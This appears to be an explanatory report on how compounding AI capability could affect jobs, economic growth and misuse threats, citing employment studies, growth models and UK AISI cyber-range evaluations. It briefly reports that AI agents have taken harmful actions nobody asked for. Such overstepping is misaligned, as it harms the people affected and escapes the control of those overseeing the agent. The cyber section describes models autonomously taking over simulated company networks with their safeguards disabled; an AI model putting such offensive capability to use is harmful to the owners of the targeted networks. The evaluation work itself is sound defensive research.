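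Once AI is fairly reliable at each step, halving its failure rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete in a row with a 50 percent chance of success. Mertens and colleagues found that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the number of steps would grow about 28 to 37 percent a year. On the path in the earlier table, AI's chance of completing a job made of ten typical tasks would rise from 3 percent in 2025 to 49 percent in 2030.

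The formula is too pessimistic if AI notices and repairs its own mistakes, or if its failures cluster in a few difficult jobs instead of spreading evenly. In the MIT data, success falls only from 60 percent to about 53 percent when a task is ten times as long. It would fall to 0.6 percent if the longer task were a simple chain with ten times as many equally risky steps. But the models in that study only had to write one short answer per task, so its results are weak evidence about jobs that take days and involve many separate actions.

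### When a person checks the work

A mistake in one step need not ruin the whole job if a person finds and fixes it before the next step depends on it. Suppose a checker catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes in the ten-step job. When AI gets 80 percent of steps right, checking raises that to 98 percent, and the chance that the whole job succeeds rises from 11 to 82 percent. When AI gets 88 percent of steps right, checking raises the chance of success from 28 to 89 percent.

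AI therefore becomes useful much earlier with a checker, and later improvements make less difference. The AI's average number of mistakes per job falls from 2 to 1.2, which saves the checker some work but doesn't transform the job. Without a checker, the same improvement could determine whether AI can do the job at all.

The saving depends on how long checking takes. If checking takes a share v of the time needed to do a task by hand, and the person redoes every failed task, the human time that remains is

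v + (1 − p)

Suppose checking AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and people redo whatever fails. At 80 percent success, people still need 30 percent of the original hours, and at 88 percent they need 22 percent. If checking takes half as long as the task, they need 70 percent and 62 percent at those same success rates. In that case, the hours can't fall below half, however good AI becomes, unless people check less. A person can often test a short program quickly, but checking a legal opinion may require reading most of the same cases. Checking also comes too late if a mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, has already done its damage.

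AI already resolves 9 percent of customer support conversations alone and handles another 76 percent together with people, according to a report by Cresta, which sells AI for customer support. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) says the calls left to people are harder because AI handles the easy ones.

### What stands between capability and employment

A company may keep people in a job that AI can do because replacing them costs too much. Krass describes an MIT study of computer vision, or AI that interprets images, which found that the work worth automating accounted for less than 4 percent of US pay. Companies have to adapt a system to their own work, and this cost is easier to justify when they can spread it over many users. The price of running AI has fallen very fast, but the cost of connecting it to a company's records, software and procedures hasn't fallen nearly as fast.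 Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, calls this the "last mile problem".

Liability can matter more than the cost of the system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. Suppose AI saves a company $50 each time it does a task, and each uncaught mistake costs $1,000. Using AI without a checker then saves money only if it fails less than 5 percent of the time. On the path in the earlier table, it would still fail 7 percent of the time in 2030. If a mistake cost $500, the company could stop checking in 2029. Steady progress would therefore affect different jobs at different times, depending largely on what their mistakes cost.

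Some knowledge is also hard to give to an AI system because nobody has written it down. An experienced nurse or sales manager has learned much of the job by practice and from colleagues. Economists call this *tacit* knowledge, unlike the *codified* knowledge in textbooks and manuals. Better models don't automatically acquire it, but companies can record more of what their staff know.

When AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, employment in that occupation can rise or fall. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and Thompson argue that the outcome depends on which tasks remain. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The work left for accounting clerks was problem-solving that needs training, so their numbers fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks were left with counting and weighing, which more people can do, so their numbers grew and their pay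 fell.

AI also creates tasks, such as supervising AI agents and reviewing their work. If people are better than AI at these tasks, the new tasks offset part of the loss. It is hard to predict how much, because AI may learn them too.

### How fast does AI spread through workplaces?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades. In their view, the main limit is how fast people, organisations and laws adapt, so even rapid gains in capability would affect work slowly. Their example is electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production around electricity and retrained their workers.

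Some people expect much faster progress. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls them the "alarmed" and says they believe AI will soon be able to do the full range of white-collar tasks.

Amodei took a position between these views in his interview with Patel. He said that what models can do is growing exponentially and fast, and that their spread through the economy is doing the same with a slight lag. He cited Anthropic's revenue growth as evidence that adoption is much faster than for earlier technologies, but said it is not instant because large companies are slow to approve new tools.

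A survey of some 7,000 French companies supports parts of both arguments. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of companies with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of the year, which is very fast adoption for a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. But only 31 percent of the companies using it had seen productivity gains, most used it mainly in support functions, and 38 percent of companies named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. Companies can evidently buy AI much faster than they can reorganise work around it, and jobs depend more on the reorganisation.

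Because of this gap, a slowdown in AI progress would not immediately stop AI's effects on jobs. Companies could spend years learning to use the models that already exist. Genre and Parpais report that the French companies expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Neither effect requires much better AI than today's.

### Employment since ChatGPT

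If AI capability is measured by success on text-based tasks, the past few years provide early but limited evidence of how growth of 10 to 20 percent a year affects jobs. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI is still modest. Most researchers instead compare occupations by how *exposed* they are to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or assist with.

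In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Employment in their sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. They find no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

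Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies have mainly hired fewer young people, and have not let more of them go. Base pay has changed little.

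There are good reasons to suspect that AI is causing the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. High interest rates, another possible cause, wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

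But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks after they adjust for the education the jobs require. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which include few small companies, than in national surveys. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the 19 percent it caused.

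*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the most exposed jobs and 8 percent in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. Permanent hires of young software developers and engineers fell 42 percent, as Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* reports. Hires of all kinds fell 22 percent in the exposed jobs, so companies had not simply switched to temporary contracts.

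Fewer young people also left these jobs. In the most exposed ones, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell 23 percent, nearly as much as the number that began. A company that loses fewer workers has fewer posts to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may reflect lower turnover rather than lower demand for staff. Total employment at the roughly 600 companies that used AI intensively did not fall significantly compared with other companies. Bergeaud and colleagues did not measure AI use until early 2026, well after the gap in hiring had appeared, so they can't establish that AI caused it.

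Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace people.

| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
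|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22 to 25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Fell 11 percent | Rose 10 percent |
| France, 21 to 29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | Fell 28 percent | Fell 8 percent |
| Canada, 15 to 29 | Hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2 to 3.0 percent | From 4.0 to 3.3 percent |

The Canadian figures cover a wider age range and count hires differently, so they don't directly contradict the others. They do show that hiring of young people can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, mentions American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when companies may have hired too many people.

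The Bank of Canada did find a growing risk of unemployment in occupations highly exposed to AI, because people in them had more trouble finding work. Job losses and resignations remained about as common as in other occupations. But the Bank measured the increase from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of it.

Where companies adjust by hiring less, layoff figures won't show most of the change. If a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year and none are replaced, it shrinks by 27 percent in three years without any layoffs. This hurts people who never get their first job. It may later hurt employers too, since beginners who aren't hired today won't become the experienced staff whose tacit knowledge AI lacks.

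Call centres are a useful test because AI has long been able to do part of the work and companies have a strong reason to use it. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

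Goldman Sachs's estimates are much larger. It puts call-centre employment at 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent in Canada and 27 percent in Germany, according to Republic World's *AI Is Killing White-Collar Jobs First*. "Below trend" compares employment with what it would have been if earlier growth had continued, so these percentages include jobs that were never created. They also cover only rich countries, where the worldwide decline began.

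The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, was still growing in 2026. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If AI were replacing call-centre workers everywhere at the same rate, this industry should have been among the first to shrink. Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may have moved to countries with lower wages instead of disappearing, and employment totals alone don't show which happened.

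## Would output, wages and unemployment change much?

If AI capability grew 10 to 20 percent a year, the US economy in 2030 would probably be 3 to 8 percent larger than without AI, and unemployment would be less than a percentage point higher. Those figures come from a single economic model and depend heavily on how widely people use AI. The claim that the economy itself could grow 10 to 20 percent a year is much stronger. That growth would require AI to take over most of the work people do, and economists disagree about how soon that could happen.

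### Tasks, machines and displaced workers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models how AI might change the US economy by 2030. The model treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Either people or capital (machines and software, including AI) can do a task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers.

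AI's effect on productivity is roughly

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × reach × use × gain

Reach is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Use is how often people or companies do those tasks with AI. Gain is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies productivity on those tasks, so a gain of 0.45 means 1.57 times as much output for the same cost. The 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. With a reach of 30 percent, use of 40 percent and a gain of 0.45, productivity rises by about 3 percent.

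Output rises further because companies invest more when machines can do more of the work. In this example the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and GDP 8.3 percent larger.

Automation also reduces the demand for cognitive workers. Their wages adjust slowly, so companies lay people off. Each year, wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job. Laid-off workers can look for jobs in other occupations, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, looking for work in the other group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations lay off workers faster than other occupations hire them.

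### Why slow tasks hold back the rest

A huge improvement in some tasks adds little to total output if the other tasks are still slow and people can't do without them. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is low when more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, output behaves like average speed on a journey. Speeding up a stretch that takes a third of the travel time can raise average speed by at most 50 percent, because the other two thirds of the time remains.

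Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links". If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti themselves use 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work, would raise output by 19 percent (they give 18).

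Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore grew by more than 40 percent a year for half a century, while the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Weak links can also raise wages in jobs that AI doesn't affect. If AI makes building designs and permits cheaper, for example, companies may start more construction projects and compete for builders.

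### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues ran their model on three sets of assumptions and did not assign probabilities to them. In the table, "above" and "below" mean higher or lower than in the same economy without AI.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | | 1.6 percent above | 8.3 percent above | 32.4 percent above |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
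| Wages in cognitive occupations | | 0.4 percent above | 0.3 percent below | 11.5 percent below |
| Wages in other occupations | | 1.1 percent above | 5.9 percent above | 33.6 percent above |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

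In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They add that no government has ever redistributed that much in response to a new technology.

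The split between lower pay and lost jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted instantly, cognitive wages would fall 42 percent, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they hardly adjusted, wages would be 3 percent higher than without AI and unemployment would reach 24 percent. Average wages depend on how easily the economy can add capital. They rise by 9.7 percent in the extreme scenario, but would fall by 9.2 percent if capital were much harder to add.

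### Where would a moderate rate fall?

The scenarios assume different growth rates for each part of AI's effect. The yearly rates in brackets follow from the values for mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, from 14 percent of tasks | 20 percent (11 percent a year) | 30 percent (24 percent a year) | 50 percent (44 percent a year) |
| Use, from 10 percent | 20 percent (22 percent a year) | 40 percent (49 percent a year) | 60 percent (67 percent a year) |
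| Productivity with AI, compared with before | 1.35 times, constant | 1.42 rising to 1.57 times (3 percent a year) | 1.57 rising to 2.23 times (11 percent a year) |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | None |

Whether a moderate rate of capability growth matches the modest or the extreme scenario depends on whether capability is measured by reach or by gain. In the extreme scenario, the gain rises by 0.10 in logs a year, so productivity on the tasks people do with AI grows about 11 percent a year. Reach grows at that same rate in the modest scenario.

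The gain affects the result much less than the other assumptions do. The next table shows the rise in GDP by 2030 for four combinations of assumptions. The figures come from the model's equations and assume, for simplicity, that displaced workers find new jobs at once.

| Reach, use and automation | Productivity with AI is 1.35 times as high | Productivity with AI is 2.23 times as high |
|---|---|---|
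| As in the modest scenario | 1.6 percent | 2.7 percent |
| As in the extreme scenario | 31 percent | 43 percent |

Giving the modest scenario the extreme scenario's gain adds only about one percentage point to GDP. Widespread automation raises output a lot even when it saves little on each task, because companies can keep adding machines but can't add people. (The full extreme scenario gives 32 percent instead of 43 because many displaced workers are still looking for jobs in 2030.)

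Suppose the share of tasks AI affects and productivity with AI both grow 15 percent a year from mid-2026. By 2030, AI would affect 23 percent of tasks and more than double productivity on them. GDP would be about 3 percent higher than without AI if use and automation followed the modest scenario, and about 8 percent higher under the substantial one. Companies' decisions about how to use AI would therefore matter at least as much as whether capability grew 10 or 20 percent a year.

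That result is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Nobody has worked out how much a longer METR time horizon or a higher ECI score would increase AI's reach, and the 2030 values are assumptions. The starting value for reach comes from records of how people use Claude, only one of several AI systems. The model also leaves out recessions and rapid progress in robotics.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

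Employment data can't yet show which scenario is right, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028. Total employment has hardly changed so far, which fits both the modest scenario and the early years of the extreme one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capability, use and productivity are growing.

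### Could the economy itself grow 10 to 20 percent a year?

AI capability could grow 15 percent a year without GDP growing that fast, and vice versa. Computing power has grown far faster than 15 percent a year without speeding up the economy. If AI could already do people's jobs, building more copies of it could make the economy grow 15 percent a year, even if AI never improved. Amodei's figure of 10 to 20 percent, from his argument about how long compute can keep tripling, refers to GDP growth.

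The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is weak evidence that such a rate could last for many years. In that scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks by 2030 and can't do more than 62 percent, because the model limits it to cognitive work. Growth from this source would have to slow once AI had taken over most of that work.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that for thousands of years new ideas, such as better farming methods, supported more people, who produced more ideas, so growth kept speeding up. This loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth has been roughly steady since 1900. AI that could produce ideas as well as people do might restart the loop and lead to lasting fast growth, because the economy can build AI systems much faster than it can raise people.

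Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a standard growth model. Suppose that 1 percent more of everything the economy can build raises output by β percent, and that 1 percent more research eventually raises productivity by 0.32 percent, an estimate from US data. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + 0.32 > 1

β is only around 0.4 today because the economy can build machines but not workers. If AI could replace workers, β would be close to 1, and the sum would be well above the threshold.

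Their second argument is that cheap AI workers could produce fast growth without any new ideas. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, and an AI system that can replace one worker costs $15,000 to build, their formula gives growth of 30 percent a year. The same formula gives 20 percent at a cost of about $27,000, 10 percent at $72,000 and 6 percent at $150,000. These figures ignore the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so the systems would have to cost less than this to produce the same growth. The $15,000 figure is based on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and would rise to $150,000 if the brain does ten times as much.

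Their third argument is that rapid automation could cause a large one-time increase in output. If AI did nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, and people and machines moved to the remaining tenth, output would rise 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise, because it leaves out the move to the remaining tasks. A 100-fold rise over 25 years would mean growth of 20 percent a year, or 10 percent a year over 48 years.

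Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections to growth of 30 percent a year. They think it unlikely that regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI, errors in economic statistics, or shortages of land, energy or capital would prevent it. They think it very unlikely that unexpectedly hard research, people's preference for human service, the precedent of earlier technologies or the limits of physics would. Because the small chances of each can add up, they conclude that such growth is about as likely as not by 2100 if AI can do nearly all work.

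An obstacle that prevents growth of 30 percent could still allow 10 to 20 percent. One of their examples of growth too slow to count as explosive is a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is 12 percent a year. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent, but it could adopt technology that other countries had already developed, while economies at the frontier need new technology to be invented first.

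### When would the weak links go?

Later work has focused on how long the last human tasks would hold growth back. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of these tasks. To estimate the delay, Jones and Tonetti measured how much faster machines have improved than people at the same tasks. The difference was about 3.6 percentage points a year across American private business and 9.5 in the computer industry.

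If AI continues the wider economy's pattern, economic growth rises only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth is 4.2 percent at the start, 6.1 percent by 2030 and 9.6 percent by 2040. So even if machines improve nearly 10 percent a year faster than people, economic growth takes well over a decade to reach that rate.

But their measurements are shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the 3.6-point difference would shrink to 0.1 points.

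Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones expects automation to come too late. It describes Jones's fastest scenario as growth of 13 percent by 2040, whereas the blog's author expects at least 30 percent.

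In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, found that growth can explode even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Korinek's 2030 scenarios can't produce such an explosion because research in them doesn't speed up automation. He and his colleagues say the scenarios probably understate AI's effect on innovation.

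Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason for caution about such simulations. The simulations assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful parts. Epoch AI still expects automated research to bring an explosion in technology, though possibly later.

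Fast growth would not guarantee higher pay. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which machines can do essentially all work and found that output rises rapidly while labour's share of it falls sharply. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

These models also give little reason to expect the economy to settle at 10 to 20 percent growth. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two cases, growth passes through that range and becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

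## How do threats change as capability compounds?

As AI capability grows, the harm people can do with it may grow several times as fast, because better AI can increase the number of attackers, attempts and successes, and the amount of damage, all at the same time. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 one model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended test network, and by December two models took over a hardened one in every completed run. Evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and in influence campaigns AI seems mostly to have increased volume. AI agents have also taken harmful actions that nobody asked for, but it is unclear whether more capable models have a stronger tendency to do so.

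### Four factors that multiply

For any one kind of attack,

expected harm in a year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this breakdown to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states. AI can raise every factor. It can let unskilled people attempt attacks, let each attacker work on many targets at once, and help an attack recover from a failed step. More capable attackers can also go after larger victims, which raises the damage when they succeed.

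Because the factors multiply, modest growth in each of them produces fast growth in the total.

| Growth in each factor a year | Growth in expected harm a year | Expected harm after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 6.7 times |
| 15 percent | 75 percent | 16 times |
| 20 percent | 107 percent | 38 times |

Real attacks would depart from this arithmetic. The success rate can't pass 100 percent, and defenders also use AI, which lowers it. And if AI becomes 20 percent more capable on some scale, there is no reason to expect each factor to rise by exactly 20 percent.

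Murray and colleagues tried to estimate that last link. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. To cover all nine kinds of attack, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and answer similar questions. They then drew many random combinations from the answers to get a range for the total harm.

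Expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases, and it rose most for amateur phishing. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine cases. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any case, and the simulated experts' reasons for this included the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure.

In the other two cases, espionage by top state teams and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's and excluded some of the worst outcomes.

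The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the models they had in mind are now well behind the frontier. The four-factor structure is more useful than the estimates because it shows which quantity people disagree about.

### When a small gain has a large effect

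Attacks, like economic production, can be held back by their hardest step, so an attack may become possible only once AI can help with that step. The simulated experts often mentioned such bottlenecks. They thought AI in 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits for attacking large infrastructure, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

Differences in skill between people can have a similar effect. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, skill at some harmful act follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the act requires skill four standard deviations above the mean. About 32 people in a million have it. If AI then gives everyone help worth half a standard deviation, anyone at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean can do it, which is 233 people in a million, or about seven times as many.

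| Skill the act requires | Capable people per million, without AI | Capable people per million, with AI's help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 159,000 | 309,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 22,800 | 66,800 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 32 | 233 | 7.3 times |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 12 times |

The same help raises the number of capable people by a larger percentage when the act is harder, because the bell curve falls proportionally faster further from the mean. If an act requires ability four standard deviations above the mean, help worth a twentieth of a standard deviation, which the average user would hardly notice, would raise the number of people capable of it by 23 percent.

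The example assumes that the bell curve holds far out in its tail, that AI helps everyone equally, and that skill is the only obstacle. If AI helps beginners a lot and near-experts very little, the people just below the threshold gain least, and the increase is smaller than sevenfold. If an attack also requires scarce materials or a lot of money, most of the newly capable people still can't carry it out. If AI can carry out the whole attack by itself, everyone with access becomes capable regardless of skill, and the increase is far larger than sevenfold.

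Most capable people also have no wish to do harm. In a country of 100 million, about 3,200 people would pass the original threshold. If one in a thousand of them were willing to do harm, about three people would be both capable and willing, and AI's help would raise that number to 23.

Harm grows more smoothly when it comes from many acts of different difficulty, because AI becomes capable of them at different times. It also grows smoothly when success is a matter of degree, as when a better-written scam message fools somewhat more of its readers. Sudden jumps in harm are likely only where a single act can do great damage and a single obstacle has been preventing it.

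### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI can get in taking them over without human help. Taking over one network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

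| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (also undefended) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
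| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Small gains in reliability can account for large changes in results like these. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, then by the linked-steps calculation, the first version of Mythos Preview would have completed each step 96.3 percent of the time and the later version 98.4 percent. That gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the success rate of the whole attack.

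Zero Energy has stronger defences than the earlier networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that nobody had deliberately built in a way to break in. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

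Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

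Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He noted that Zero Energy may even be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

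A pass-or-fail test can make progress look more sudden than it is. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on tasks of graded difficulty, using real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks. Those are large gains, but an attacker with GPT-6 Astra would still fail at most of the hard tasks.

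AI models' cyber skills have improved far faster than 10 to 20 percent a year. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By May, AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly, because only six took a person eight hours or more.

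### Flaws, attacks and cryptography

Outside the laboratory, the effects appear first in the number of known software flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later put the June figure at about 1,550 and the increase at more than threefold. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total across all organisations passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

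More disclosures do not necessarily mean more harm, because much of the rise comes from defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. Reporting habits also differ between organisations. Epoch AI points out that the Linux project, which develops the open-source operating system, began reporting thousands of older fixes in 2024. Still, each disclosure creates work and helps attackers know where to look. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several other organisations in November suggest that hurried fixes are causing failures.

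Google's security researchers have tracked how many flaws attackers use. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), with yearly totals converted to monthly averages.

| Flaws per month | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 2.1 times |
| Exploited by attackers | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August 2026) | 1.7 times |
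| Exploited before a fix existed | 8 (2025) | 11 (2026) | 1.4 times |
| Exploited and rated high risk | 2.3 (2025) | 9.4 (January to August 2026) | 4 times |

Attackers used only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the flaws they used were more serious than before. Flaws Google classes as high-risk account for the entire increase in its exploitation totals, since exploitation of all other flaws stayed at 8.25 a month in both years.

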